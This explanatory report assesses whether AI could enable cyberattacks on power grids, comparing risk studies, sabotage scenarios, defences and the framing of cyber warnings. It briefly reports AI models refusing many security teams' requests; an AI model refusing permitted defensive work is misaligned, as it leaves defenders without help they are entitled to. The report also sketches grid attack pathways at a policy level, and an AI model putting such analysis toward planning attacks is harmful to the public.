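In an invented example, four groups that each make one attempt a year, with a 5% chance of success and $500 million of damage per success, would cause an expected $100 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of those four numbers by half, expected damage would rise about fivefold, to $506 million. Modest increases in several factors can therefore add more expected damage than a large increase in one.

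An attacker has to complete every step, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Raising one step to 100% increases this only to 13%, but raising all ten to 90% increases it to 35%. However, a single very difficult step limits the whole attack. If attackers have a 5% chance of getting from the office network to the breakers, their overall chance can't exceed 5%, even if every other step is certain to succeed.

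Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so Murray and colleagues used ranges. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. For quantities such as damage, the researchers fitted a curve with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the ends of the curve and m is its peak. If the most likely damage is $100 million but it could be anywhere from $20 million to $1 billion, the mean is about $237 million, more than twice the most likely value. A computer then draws a random value for each of the four numbers, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

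### Two scenarios for sabotaging a grid

Two of SaferAI's nine scenarios involve electricity companies. In both, a leading government hacking unit gets in through a flaw nobody else knows about, moves from the office network to the control systems, and waits. During an international crisis, it opens breakers at many sites, while trying to keep the damage too small to provoke full-scale retaliation.

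In the smaller scenario, tens of thousands of a regional utility's roughly 500,000 customers lose power for several hours to several days. In the larger one, the target serves 7 to 9 million customers across several states. The attackers open breakers at about 30 substations, which cuts off around a million customers and removes 3 to 5 GW of demand. The accident in Virginia in July 2026 removed about 3.8 GW without a wider failure, which suggests that a large grid could withstand the sudden change. Those million customers would still be without power, but crews could close the breakers by hand unless the attackers had also damaged equipment.

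The estimates behind these two scenarios are weaker than they might appear, because they came from an AI model rather than human experts. SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible values. SaferAI also approached 43 human experts, but the nine who took part estimated only a scenario about ransomware at small businesses.

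In the ransomware scenario, where both humans and simulated experts gave estimates, the two groups' probabilities were similar. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and some human estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. If the same pattern holds for the grid, the study understates the danger to it.

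The study found that AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, including both grid scenarios. For the larger utility, the simulated experts estimated that the AI available at the time couldn't yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a model able to do every task in the study's benchmarks probably could. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they provide mainly to help experts see where they disagree.

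The method has two limitations when applied to the grid. It doesn't model defenders' response in detail, though they will use AI too. It also works by adjusting the number of attacks that already happen. SaferAI left out amateur hackers because they generally can't attack critical infrastructure today. If AI made them able to, the method would miss their attacks because it would be multiplying a starting number of zero.

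The study's "state of the art" setting is also out of date. It reflects AI as of October 2025, when the best results the study found were 55% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. A year later, models could move through a well-protected network on their own. The study's other setting, in which AI can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, probably describes today's best models better.

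### What would a $100 billion blackout take?

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the British research institute GovAI, works backward from $100 billion in damage to the attack that would cause it. It estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid.

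A blackout that left a hundred million people without power for seven days would total 700 million person-days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of outage, or 56,250 customer-days, so the first blackout would be about 12,000 times as large. A customer is usually a household or a business, so counting people in Ukraine instead would reduce the ratio to perhaps 5,000.

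GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $143 per person per day without power, which seems reasonable compared with the accidental blackout of August 2003. Most of the roughly 50 million people affected had power again within two days. If each person lost power for one day, that rate would give a total of about $7 billion. The official investigation estimated the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. A blackout in deep winter could cost much more per day, because people can freeze and pipes can burst.

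Attackers could try to keep so many people without power in two ways. One is to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, such as large transformers. Grids have protective relays and sometimes mechanical safety devices to prevent such damage, so attackers would have to defeat these protections at many sites. The other is to start a chain of failures and then keep operators from restoring power. Accidental chains of failures cut power to tens of millions of people in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but most of them had it back within a day or two. To prolong a blackout, attackers would have to keep interfering at many sites while thousands of engineers worked to stop them.

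GovAI found no single technical problem that AI could solve to make such an attack possible. The main constraint is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* counts more than 7,000 power plants in the United States on three independent networks, and a chain of failures doesn't normally spread from one network to another.

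GovAI argues that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures specifically meant to prevent it. An AI that enabled less skilled attackers to carry out such an attack would probably enable them to do worse things in other areas, so its developer should already have restricted it. The most capable governments may be able to carry out the attack without AI, and fear of retaliation probably holds them back outside a war. GovAI considers an attack causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier to carry out and a more useful threshold.

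This argument about when to act is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the larger attack is impossible. It also relies on governments being cautious, and fear of retaliation offers little protection once a war has started.

### An insurer's version

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes an earlier scenario in which malicious software gets into the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States. The software damages 50 generators by switching them out of step with the grid. Researchers damaged a diesel generator this way in Idaho in 2007. In the scenario, the grid collapses and 93 million people lose power, some for less than a day and others for weeks. The report estimates the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario.

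| Event or scenario | Who loses power | For how long | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | – |
| Murray and colleagues, regional utility | Tens of thousands of customers | Hours to days | – |
| Murray and colleagues, multi-state utility | About 1 million customers | – | – |
| North America, 2003 (accident) | About 50 million people | Mostly under two days | $4–10 billion in the US |
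| GovAI | About 100 million people | About a week | $100 billion |
| Lloyd's | 93 million people | A day to several weeks | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |

At GovAI's figure for the daily cost per person, $243 billion corresponds to about 18 days without power for each of the 93 million people. Many of them get power back much sooner in the Lloyd's scenario, so its researchers must have assumed a higher daily cost, partly because they counted several years of lost economic output.

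More importantly, Lloyd's assumed that one piece of software could damage 50 generators, whereas GovAI stresses the variety of skills that attackers would need at different sites. The Lloyd's assumption is more plausible if many plants use the same controllers with the same flaw. If their equipment and settings differ, the attackers have to repeat much of the work for each plant. The Lloyd's scenario was meant to help insurers estimate possible losses, so it didn't need to show that anyone could carry it out.

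### Do the results of 2026 weaken GovAI's constraint?

The constraint that GovAI identified is partly a shortage of labour. Coordinating hundreds of attacks used to require hundreds of skilled people, but AI agents could do much of that work. Breaking into 100 company networks like Zero Energy would cost $16,800, at $168 each. Many copies of a model can also work in parallel, each studying the manuals for a different plant.

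Speed would help attackers stay hidden too. Suppose they need access to 100 utilities, and each has a 5% chance of discovering them before the attack. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI shortens the preparations enough to reduce the risk at each utility to 0.5%, the chance that none discovers them rises to 61%. This calculation exaggerates the attackers' problem because it treats discoveries as independent and assumes that one is enough to ruin the plan. But warnings do spread, so a discovery at one utility can lead others to search their own networks.

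Other parts of the constraint have changed less. The Astra models learned by trial and error, which does no harm in a simulation. In a working substation, a mistaken command may open a breaker early and alert the operators. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks without necessarily setting off alarms. But Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt could disrupt a plant and reveal the intruder. Attackers could practise on copies of the equipment, but they would have to find out exactly what each site uses and buy or simulate it.

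Attackers using AI inside a computer network can't stop a crew that has disconnected the remote controls and is closing breakers by hand. To prolong the outage, the attackers would have to destroy equipment or strike again whenever operators reconnected their systems.

The 2026 results therefore weaken GovAI's constraint most for breaking in and least for keeping the power off. This makes smaller attacks more likely before it makes the largest ones feasible. A group that could once attack only one utility might attack ten, and groups that previously lacked the ability might attack one. Former US officials told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one large one if they destroyed unprecedented amounts of data or shut companies down.

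It also suggests that $10 billion is still a high threshold for an early warning. At GovAI's cost per person per day, $10 billion is equivalent to 70 million person-days without power, such as 10 million people losing power for a week. That is more than 1,000 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015. An AI developer that waited for evidence that its model could cause this much disruption might have no warning of the first attack that blacked out a single city for a few days.

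### What AI gives defenders

A utility can use the same capabilities to look for its own weaknesses before an attacker does. If a test like Zero Energy cost $168 in computing, running one every month would cost about $2,000 a year, plus staff time to set up the tests and deal with the results. Few small utilities could afford to hire human experts that often. Utilities should test a copy of their OT network, because an agent that probes live controllers could cause an outage.

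Defenders already have the network maps, passwords and equipment lists that an attacker has to discover, and they can run an AI model for longer than an attacker would dare to stay inside the network. But finding a flaw is usually quicker than fixing it. If AI finds 200 flaws in a week and the next maintenance shutdown is six months away, the utility needs to know which flaws lie on a route to the breakers and how to block those routes in the meantime.

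The safeguards that slow attackers can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models refuse requests from many security teams. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for defenders it has vetted. A small utility with one IT employee may find it harder than a large company to get approval, or even to learn that the programme exists.

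Governments have started to help. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and leading AI companies to patch flaws together before attackers exploit them. The order also told federal agencies to make AI security tools easier for organizations such as local utilities to get, S&P Global reports. The association of public utilities has launched a programme, funded by the Energy Department, to assess and improve its members' security, including their OT security. The British government is trying out advanced models in its own cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

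AI could also help with the problem that CISA's team exposed, where staff had too many false alarms to notice the real ones. A model that sorted the alarms well could let a small team respond within minutes to real alarms they would otherwise miss. But if it sorted them badly, it would hide an intruder more effectively than the false alarms had, so staff would need to check a sample of the alarms it dismissed.

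Some of the best protections don't depend on which side has the better AI, so they will work just as well against future models. They include controllers that can't be reached from the internet, mechanical devices that stop turbines from spinning too fast, spare transformers, and crews that have practised running the grid by hand.

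## What is the framing problem in talking about new technology?

People make different decisions about the same facts depending on how someone describes them, and every description favours some decisions over others. People eventually correct a bad description of a familiar danger, such as storms, through experience, but they have little experience against which to check a description of a new technology.

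### The same facts in different words

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. They had to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group saw the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other as deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
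|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Both rows offer the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Yet most students avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved and chose it when they read about deaths.

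Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further life changes the judgement by less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that *x* lives feel like √x. Saving 200 people for certain feels like a gain of √200, or 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 feels like 1/3 × √600, or 8.2, so the certain option looks better. But 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 2/3 × √600, or 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad.

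A later project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found the same effect, about half as large. Some psychologists object that the wordings aren't quite equivalent, because a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

A utility's engineer faces the same choice of words. Suppose an upgrade would cut the chance of a serious outage from 2% a year to 1%. The engineer can tell the board that the upgrade raises the chance of a year without a serious outage from 98% to 99%, that it halves the annual risk, or that it cuts the chance of at least one serious outage in ten years from 18% to 10% (if each year's risk is independent). All three statements are true, but the first makes the upgrade sound hardly worth buying.

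### Different facts in the foreground

Framing can also mean stressing some facts and leaving others in the background. In the standard definition, given by the communication scholar Robert Entman in 1993, a frame makes some aspects of a situation more prominent and so promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig published its analysis of a ransomware attack that used an AI agent. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) stressed that no human had directed the individual steps once the attack was under way. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* said at the top that the agent hadn't done every step, though it had made the attack simpler and faster. Scholes (2026), in *The “first”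 fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reported a colleague's view that a human was still directing the model and doing it without much skill. The attacker had not stored any decryption keys or given a bitcoin address for the ransom.

The attacking agent got in through a known flaw in a server exposed to the internet. A reader who learns this first will probably ask why nobody had patched it, while one who reads only that the attack was "fully autonomous" may conclude that AI caused the problem and that the remedy is a new kind of defence. Part of the disagreement is about the word "autonomous", because some definitions include an agent that carries out each step by itself after a person has started it and others don't.

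Even a speaker who wants to be neutral has to choose a frame, because they must start with one fact, pick a period and compare the risk with something. An official describing July's attack in Britain could start with the hostile state or with the small size of the generator. Giving a minister all the technical logs doesn't avoid this choice, because someone still has to decide what the minister reads first.

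Some frames are still better than others. A frame can mislead even if every statement in it is true, and one way to check is to ask whether listeners would change their decision if they learned what the speaker left out. The board in the example might well change its decision if it had heard only that the upgrade "halves the risk", since halving a one-in-a-million risk is rarely worth much.

### Why cybersecurity is hard to explain

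de Bruijn and Janssen (2017), in *Building Cybersecurity Awareness*, asked why most people have heard of cybersecurity but few act as if it were urgent. They work at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and they gave four reasons.

Cyberattacks are mostly invisible. They produce no images like those of tanks in a war, and banks that repay fraud victims have good reason to keep quiet about it. An attack on the grid is obvious if it causes a blackout, but Volt Typhoon was inside a small Massachusetts utility for 300 days without causing anything its customers could notice.

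The problem is also complex because it involves both people and machines. De Bruijn and Janssen contrast it with climate change, where a country can replace a polluting power plant with a cleaner one. No single purchase makes a company secure if its staff still choose weak passwords.

The impact of an attack is unclear beforehand and often afterward. People tend to think attackers will choose somebody else and that victims must have been careless. It is also hard to show that security is working, because a year without a break-in could be luck.

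Finally, people disagree about the remedies. Watching a network for intruders means watching employees as well, which reduces their privacy. Even people who accept that the danger is real may oppose what a government wants to do about it.

de Bruijn and Janssen add seven paradoxes, in which policymakers have good reasons to go in two opposite directions. Whichever way a speaker argues, an opponent can use the other side as a counterargument. The cases in the last column are not theirs.

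| Question | Paradox | A case from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| How much protection? | Governments want people to protect their data, but also want access to it | Utilities and criminals use the same encryption |
| How much cooperation between countries? | Countries need one another's help, but may be hacking one another | The US warns of attacks on its grid and reportedly carried one out in Caracas |
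| Who is the enemy? | The damage is often visible, but the attacker is hard to identify | Investigators disagree about which Russian agency attacked Polish wind farms |
| How much to spend? | Spending little looks careless, and spending a lot looks worried or wasteful | A utility that asks for a large security budget may alarm its customers |
| How much to reveal? | Publicity costs a company trust, but secrecy removes the urgency | The British public learned of July's attack a month later |
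| How will others use the data? | Data that improve people's lives can also harm them | Meter readings improve forecasts and show when a home is empty |
| Who should provide security? | Those who could provide it may not suffer when it fails | A battery maker's weak password could cause a blackout for other people |

### Why fear and enthusiasm both backfire

In a dystopian account, nobody is ever safe and the consequences will be devastating. De Bruijn and Janssen sum up the objection to such accounts as "Hell does not sell". They cite research on climate communication by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, in which frightening messages tended to produce denial, apathy and fatalism. They argue that people who react this way become receptive to the claim that the whole problem is a hoax.

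In a utopian account, everything will be fine if people act. Gerdien de Vries found that positive messages about low-carbon technology could make people feel manipulated, which may increase opposition in the long run.

The millennium bug was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent billions, and programmers repaired many systems before the date. No disaster followed, which made it easy to say that the experts had exaggerated. A warning that people act on can therefore look like a false alarm afterward.

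### Six strategies and the support for them

Instead, de Bruijn and Janssen recommend "evidence-based framing". By this they mean that a message should rest on facts, and that facts need a good frame if anyone is to act on them. They propose six strategies:

| Strategy | Support they offer |
|---|---|
| Don't exaggerate | The research on frightening climate messages |
| Make clear who the villains are | De Bruijn's own model of how politicians persuade |
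| Show the people who protect us, and their successes | A comparison with large construction projects |
| Connect security to other values, such as jobs and growth | The way campaigners promote environmental policy |
| Adapt the message to each audience's daily life | Reasoning and examples |
| Connect security to an issue that already worries people | One example, the terrorist group Islamic State |

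Of the paper's six strategies, avoiding exaggeration has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from another field. The other five rest mostly on judgement. The paper contains no experiment on whether any of the six changes what people do about cybersecurity, so "evidence-based" refers to what the messages should contain, not to proof that the strategies work. Its main cybersecurity source on framing is an analysis of how well-known specialists talk, which can show that they dramatize but not how listeners react.

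The claim that poor framing led to policy failure is also untested. The grid is a partial counterexample, because US regulators approved the mandatory CIP standards in 2008, nine years before the paper appeared.

Some of the strategies conflict with the paper's insistence on facts. One is to cast as the villain a country that has already played that role in other areas, but a bad reputation doesn't show who carried out a particular attack. After the attack in Britain, the government at first blamed nobody, so a spokesperson who needed a villain at that point would have had to name one before the evidence was in. Using the fear of terrorism to promote cybersecurity is also hard to reconcile with the advice not to exaggerate.

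De Bruijn and Janssen define message framing as making the main arguments clear and hard to challenge. That suits a campaign for stronger passwords, where the right answer is known, but it is a poor aim when a utility's board has to decide whether to connect an AI agent to its control room, because the board needs to be able to challenge what it hears.

### How something becomes a security matter

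A frame can also change who gets to decide. In the 1990s, scholars known as the Copenhagen School argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and an audience accepts this, a process they called securitization. Leaders can then justify secrecy, emergency spending or powers that people would otherwise refuse them.

Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in their 2009 paper *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*. They described three patterns in how people talk about cyber threats:

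- **Hypersecuritization** means describing a chain of disasters, in which one failed network brings down power, banks and hospitals together. Nothing on that scale has happened, so speakers borrow comparisons from war, such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor".
- **Everyday security practices** tie the threat to ordinary experience. If anyone's home computer can become part of an attack, everyone has a duty to help and everyone is a possible suspect.
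- **Technification** presents the matter as one for experts, which makes their recommendations look politically neutral.

The main case was Estonia in 2007, where floods of internet traffic disrupted government, bank and newspaper websites during a dispute with Russia. Some officials and reporters called it the first war in cyberspace, although it killed nobody and did no lasting physical damage.

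Securitization theory explains how a claim gains authority, but not whether the claim is true. The doctoral thesis *A Critical Reflection on the Construction of the Cyberterrorist Threat* examines how Britain came to rank cyberterrorism against its infrastructure as a "Tier One" threat in 2010, although no such attack had occurred. The ranking had some basis, because the government's list put terrorists under the same heading as foreign states and organized criminals, who were already active. That broad heading was a reasonable guide to spending on defence, but it was misleading as evidence about terrorists.

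Technification matters most for AI in the grid. If only specialists can judge whether a model is safe, the public can't easily question how much risk those specialists accept on its behalf. Yet how much risk to accept is partly a question of values, such as how much customers should pay to avoid a rare blackout.

### Words that don't have settled meanings

New technology makes risks harder to explain, partly because experts haven't agreed on terms. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of US officials, researchers and companies from five sectors, including energy. Participants repeatedly struggled to distinguish AI safety, AI security and cybersecurity. NIST has one framework for AI risks and another for cybersecurity, and companies weren't sure which applied to a given problem.

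The word "safety" is especially confusing for a utility because AI researchers use it for false or biased output as well as for physical harm. A vendor could truthfully call a chatbot "safety-tested" even if no one had checked what happens when an operator follows its advice.

The workshop also found no agreement on what counts as an AI incident. If a demand forecast is wrong because someone falsified the weather data, the utility can report it through established channels for cyber incidents, but there is no obvious channel if the model has drifted. The utility may have to decide whom to tell before it knows the cause, and regulators' incident counts will depend on what utilities assume about the cause.

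Responsibility was just as unclear. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives pass to one another. Crichton and colleagues also found that federal reports often listed uses of AI without saying whether those uses involved generative or older models, and whether they were in service or only possible. Readers can't tell a proven forecasting tool from an idea for an AI controller.

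Microsoft paid for the workshop, and one of its employees is a co-author. That is a reason to treat the recommendations carefully, but Microsoft has little obvious interest in inventing confusion about definitions. The bigger limitation is that the participants were invited, so the workshop can show that such confusion exists but not how common it is.

### Claims that expire

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, who broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls AI "a turning point for cybersecurity". The two judgements are largely compatible, since the first describes what attackers had done by mid-2025 and the second describes where the technology is heading. But quoting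 the first today without its date gives a false picture, because the summary came out in January 2026 and by April a model had completed a whole attack on a simulated company network.

People can agree that AI has changed cyber conflict and still disagree about who benefits. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) accepts that worries about AI-powered attacks are "no longer theoretical", but expects AI to help defenders more than attackers because it is better at detection than at deception.

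Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. According to a background paper for the 2025 meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years. Hospitals still needed radiologists when the paper was written. In 1997 an astrophysicist thought it might take a century for a computer to beat the best humans at the board game Go, but it took 19 years.

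In 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a research project at New York University. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that ESET stood by its claim. The software existed and used AI, but no criminal had attacked anyone with it. A manager who had read only the word "first" could easily have missed that no attack had taken place.

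A July 2017 US Homeland Security analysis of narratives about AI, listed in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Week 9 Readings and Videos*, shows how quickly the subject of discussion changes. According to OODA Loop's *DHS Issues Report on AI Risk to Critical Infrastructure*, most of the discussion was about benefits, attention to safety hazards was falling, and worry about jobs was rising. Technology companies had a large and mostly positive presence in the discussion, while government had a small and often negative one.

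The analysts named four risks to prepare for: mass job losses, privacy, ignorance of the technology's limits, and failures of safety and ethics. They did not list attackers using AI. OODA Loop doesn't report the sample or the method, so these findings are hard to assess. At best, they describe what people were talking about five years before ChatGPT. They can't show how dangerous AI was then or what people think in 2026.

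### Where the 80% came from

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, is subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of the four authors were at MIT's business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-driven software for measuring cyber risk.

The paper's table shows how the figure was reached. The paper classed eight criminal groups as AI users, and those groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks in its records, or 80.83%. It counted every attack by these groups, whether or not the attack involved AI. If one gang member had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method would count all the gang's attacks.

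The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. For four of the eight groups, the only source in the table is an advisory from CISA. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 attacks, or three-quarters of the supposedly AI-driven total. For a fifth group, Akira, the source is a web page whose title warns of AI-driven attacks to come in 2025, after the period the paper covers.

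Siegel and colleagues also describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks in 2017, as AI-powered attacks. Both spread automatically, but so did the Morris worm of 1988, which followed fixed instructions.

The wording became stronger as the figure spread. The body of the paper attributes 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but its summary says that AI "drives" the attacks, and its title already contains the exaggeration that the trade press later repeated. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan linked to the paper in its *Newsletter #59*. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told security professionals that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

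Security researchers criticized the paper in October, and MIT took it down within days. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that a note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel replied that the paper mainly argued that the use of AI in ransomware was growing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but neither depends on the 80% figure. No revised version appears to have followed.

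The number mattered because a utility that believes AI drives most ransomware may buy AI-based defences first. Gooding cites incident data from several security companies in which attackers usually got in through stolen passwords and unpatched flaws, which call for two-factor authentication and updates instead.

Gooding also writes for a security company, so a commercial interest doesn't by itself make someone wrong. The difference is that readers can check Gooding's claim about the advisories by opening them. Non-profits have interests too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, funded the 2025 expert meeting, but the participants reached a fairly calm conclusion about attackers.

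Some of the critics' statements have also become outdated. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, wrote in October 2025 that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident. Nine months later, Sysdig documented one. Beaumont was right about the paper, but a manager who remembered only that AI ransomware was a myth would soon have been wrong.

### Is alarm justified if nobody listens to quiet warnings?

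Some people would defend a degree of exaggeration. Experts have warned politely for years, they argue, and institutions move only when they are frightened.

In 2018 UK CRC, a group of British computing researchers, warned in written evidence on critical infrastructure that AI could search software for new weaknesses without human help, which AI models now do. It also saw a danger that Britain was defending itself against "the previous generation of attack methods". GAO warned in 2019 about simultaneous attacks on small power sites, but this led to tighter rules only in March 2026.

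Pressure has also worked. An article in Lawfare recounts how companies and policymakers pushed Microsoft to improve its security in the early 2000s. About 8,500 employees stopped developing Windows features, and the company spent two months retraining its staff.

These cases support persistence and pressure more than exaggeration. Computer worms had already done widespread damage by the time Microsoft acted, so its critics could point to real losses and a company that could prevent more of them. GAO's quiet warning succeeded, though seven years is a long time to leave a known gap open. UK CRC was right about the technology, but that doesn't prove that the government ignored its warning, or that a more dramatic one would have achieved more.

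People remember the quiet warnings that came true, but nobody keeps a list of the quiet ones that led to repairs or of the loud ones that came to nothing. Without both lists, it is impossible to say which kind of warning works better.

The best argument for alarm is the size of the possible loss. If a $10 million programme would prevent a $10 billion blackout, it is worth paying for as long as the chance of that blackout is above 0.1%. A speaker can therefore truthfully argue for urgent action against an unlikely event by giving both the size of the loss and its low probability. A speaker who instead says the blackout is coming may get the money this year, but will have to explain the failed prediction next year if it hasn't happened by then.

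## How have warnings about the grid been framed, and what followed?

Two of the five episodes below involved claims of a cyberattack that investigators disproved within weeks. The other three started from a real weakness, but some people who described it went well beyond the evidence. Those claims are harder to settle because a disaster that hasn't happened may still happen.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

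Since at least 1991, Americans have compared cyberattacks to Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor. The best-known example is *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), a speech by Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, to business leaders in New York. He described attackers derailing trains full of lethal chemicals, contaminating cities' water and shutting down the grid "across large parts of the country". He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

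The evidence in the speech was milder than the warning. Floods of internet traffic had disrupted some banks' websites, and a virus called Shamoon had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Those were office computers, and the company kept producing oil. Panetta also said that intruders had got into the control systems of American infrastructure, but didn't say where.

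Panetta wanted Congress to pass a bill setting basic security standards for power plants, pipelines and water systems. Republicans had rejected a cybersecurity bill that August because of its cost to companies, according to Utility Dive. Panetta's department was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity and raising key parts of that budget while other spending was under pressure.

The Senate blocked the bill again in November 2012. In February 2013 President Obama signed an order that led NIST to write its voluntary cybersecurity framework, which many utilities now use. Panetta had said in his speech that the administration was already considering such an order, so the order can't be attributed entirely to the speech.

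*Cyber Pearl Harbor*, by Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton of the University of Utah, traces the analogy in its title from 1991 to just before the 2016 US election. The analogy's meaning hardly changed over that period. Government officials did the most to spread it, and news media repeated their claims uncritically, although the claims often lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack.

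In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argue that the Pearl Harbor analogy did harm. While officials prepared for an attack on infrastructure, Russia interfered in the election. They quote the security analyst James Lewis, who compared this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

Their account shows how a metaphor could narrow attention, but it does not show that this one caused the failure of 2016. By then, the director of national intelligence had already told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. Panetta was right that hackers could attack a grid, since they cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. But in the 35 years since people began using the analogy, no cyberattack has paralysed a country in the way he described. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* draws on the history of technology,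 past wars and disaster research to argue that such scenarios are unrealistic.

### The laptop in Vermont

On 29 December 2016, the US government announced sanctions on Russia for interfering in the election. It also published a list of internet addresses and other traces it associated with Russian hackers, so that companies could look for them. The next day Burlington Electric, a small city-owned utility in Vermont, found that one of its laptops had contacted an address on the list and reported this to the government.

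That evening The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a Vermont utility. Vermont's governor called Vladimir Putin one of the world's "leading thugs", and one of the state's senators spoke of attempts to shut down the grid in the middle of winter. Burlington Electric said the same night that the laptop wasn't connected to its grid systems, and the Post corrected the story. On 2 January the paper reported that Russian government hackers did not appear to have targeted the utility. An employee checking a Yahoo email account had connected the laptop to an internet address that many innocent users also contact.

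A match was weak evidence of a break-in. Suppose US utilities check 300,000 laptops, and one in 1,000 has contacted a listed address for innocent reasons. That gives 300 false matches. If Russian hackers have broken into three other laptops that also match, only about 1% of the matches are real. A match is a good reason to examine a laptop, as Burlington Electric did, before anyone announces an attack.

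Nobody has shown that the officials lied. The story was an attractive scoop, and it was easy to believe because officials had just accused Russia of an attack and hackers had cut power in Kyiv less than two weeks earlier. The utility complained that officials had given the press inaccurate information, and other companies may have concluded that reporting a minor finding to the government was risky.

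The Post's story was wrong about Vermont, and it led to no major decision about the grid. In March 2018, however, US agencies reported that Russian government hackers had been getting into American energy companies' networks since at least March 2016 and collecting information about control systems.

### Spain and Portugal lose power

When most of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, nobody knew why. Within hours, the president of Andalusia, a region in southern Spain, said a cyberattack was the most likely cause, citing the region's cybersecurity centre. A Portuguese minister said an attack was possible. António Costa, president of the European Council, said there was no sign of one, and Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, declined to rule out any cause.

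"We haven't ruled it out" is true of almost every possible cause in the first hours of a blackout, but listeners can easily take it as a hint that there was a cyberattack. Past blackouts suggested that an accident was more likely. Accidents had cut power to tens of millions of people several times, and no known cyberattack had caused an outage nearly that large.

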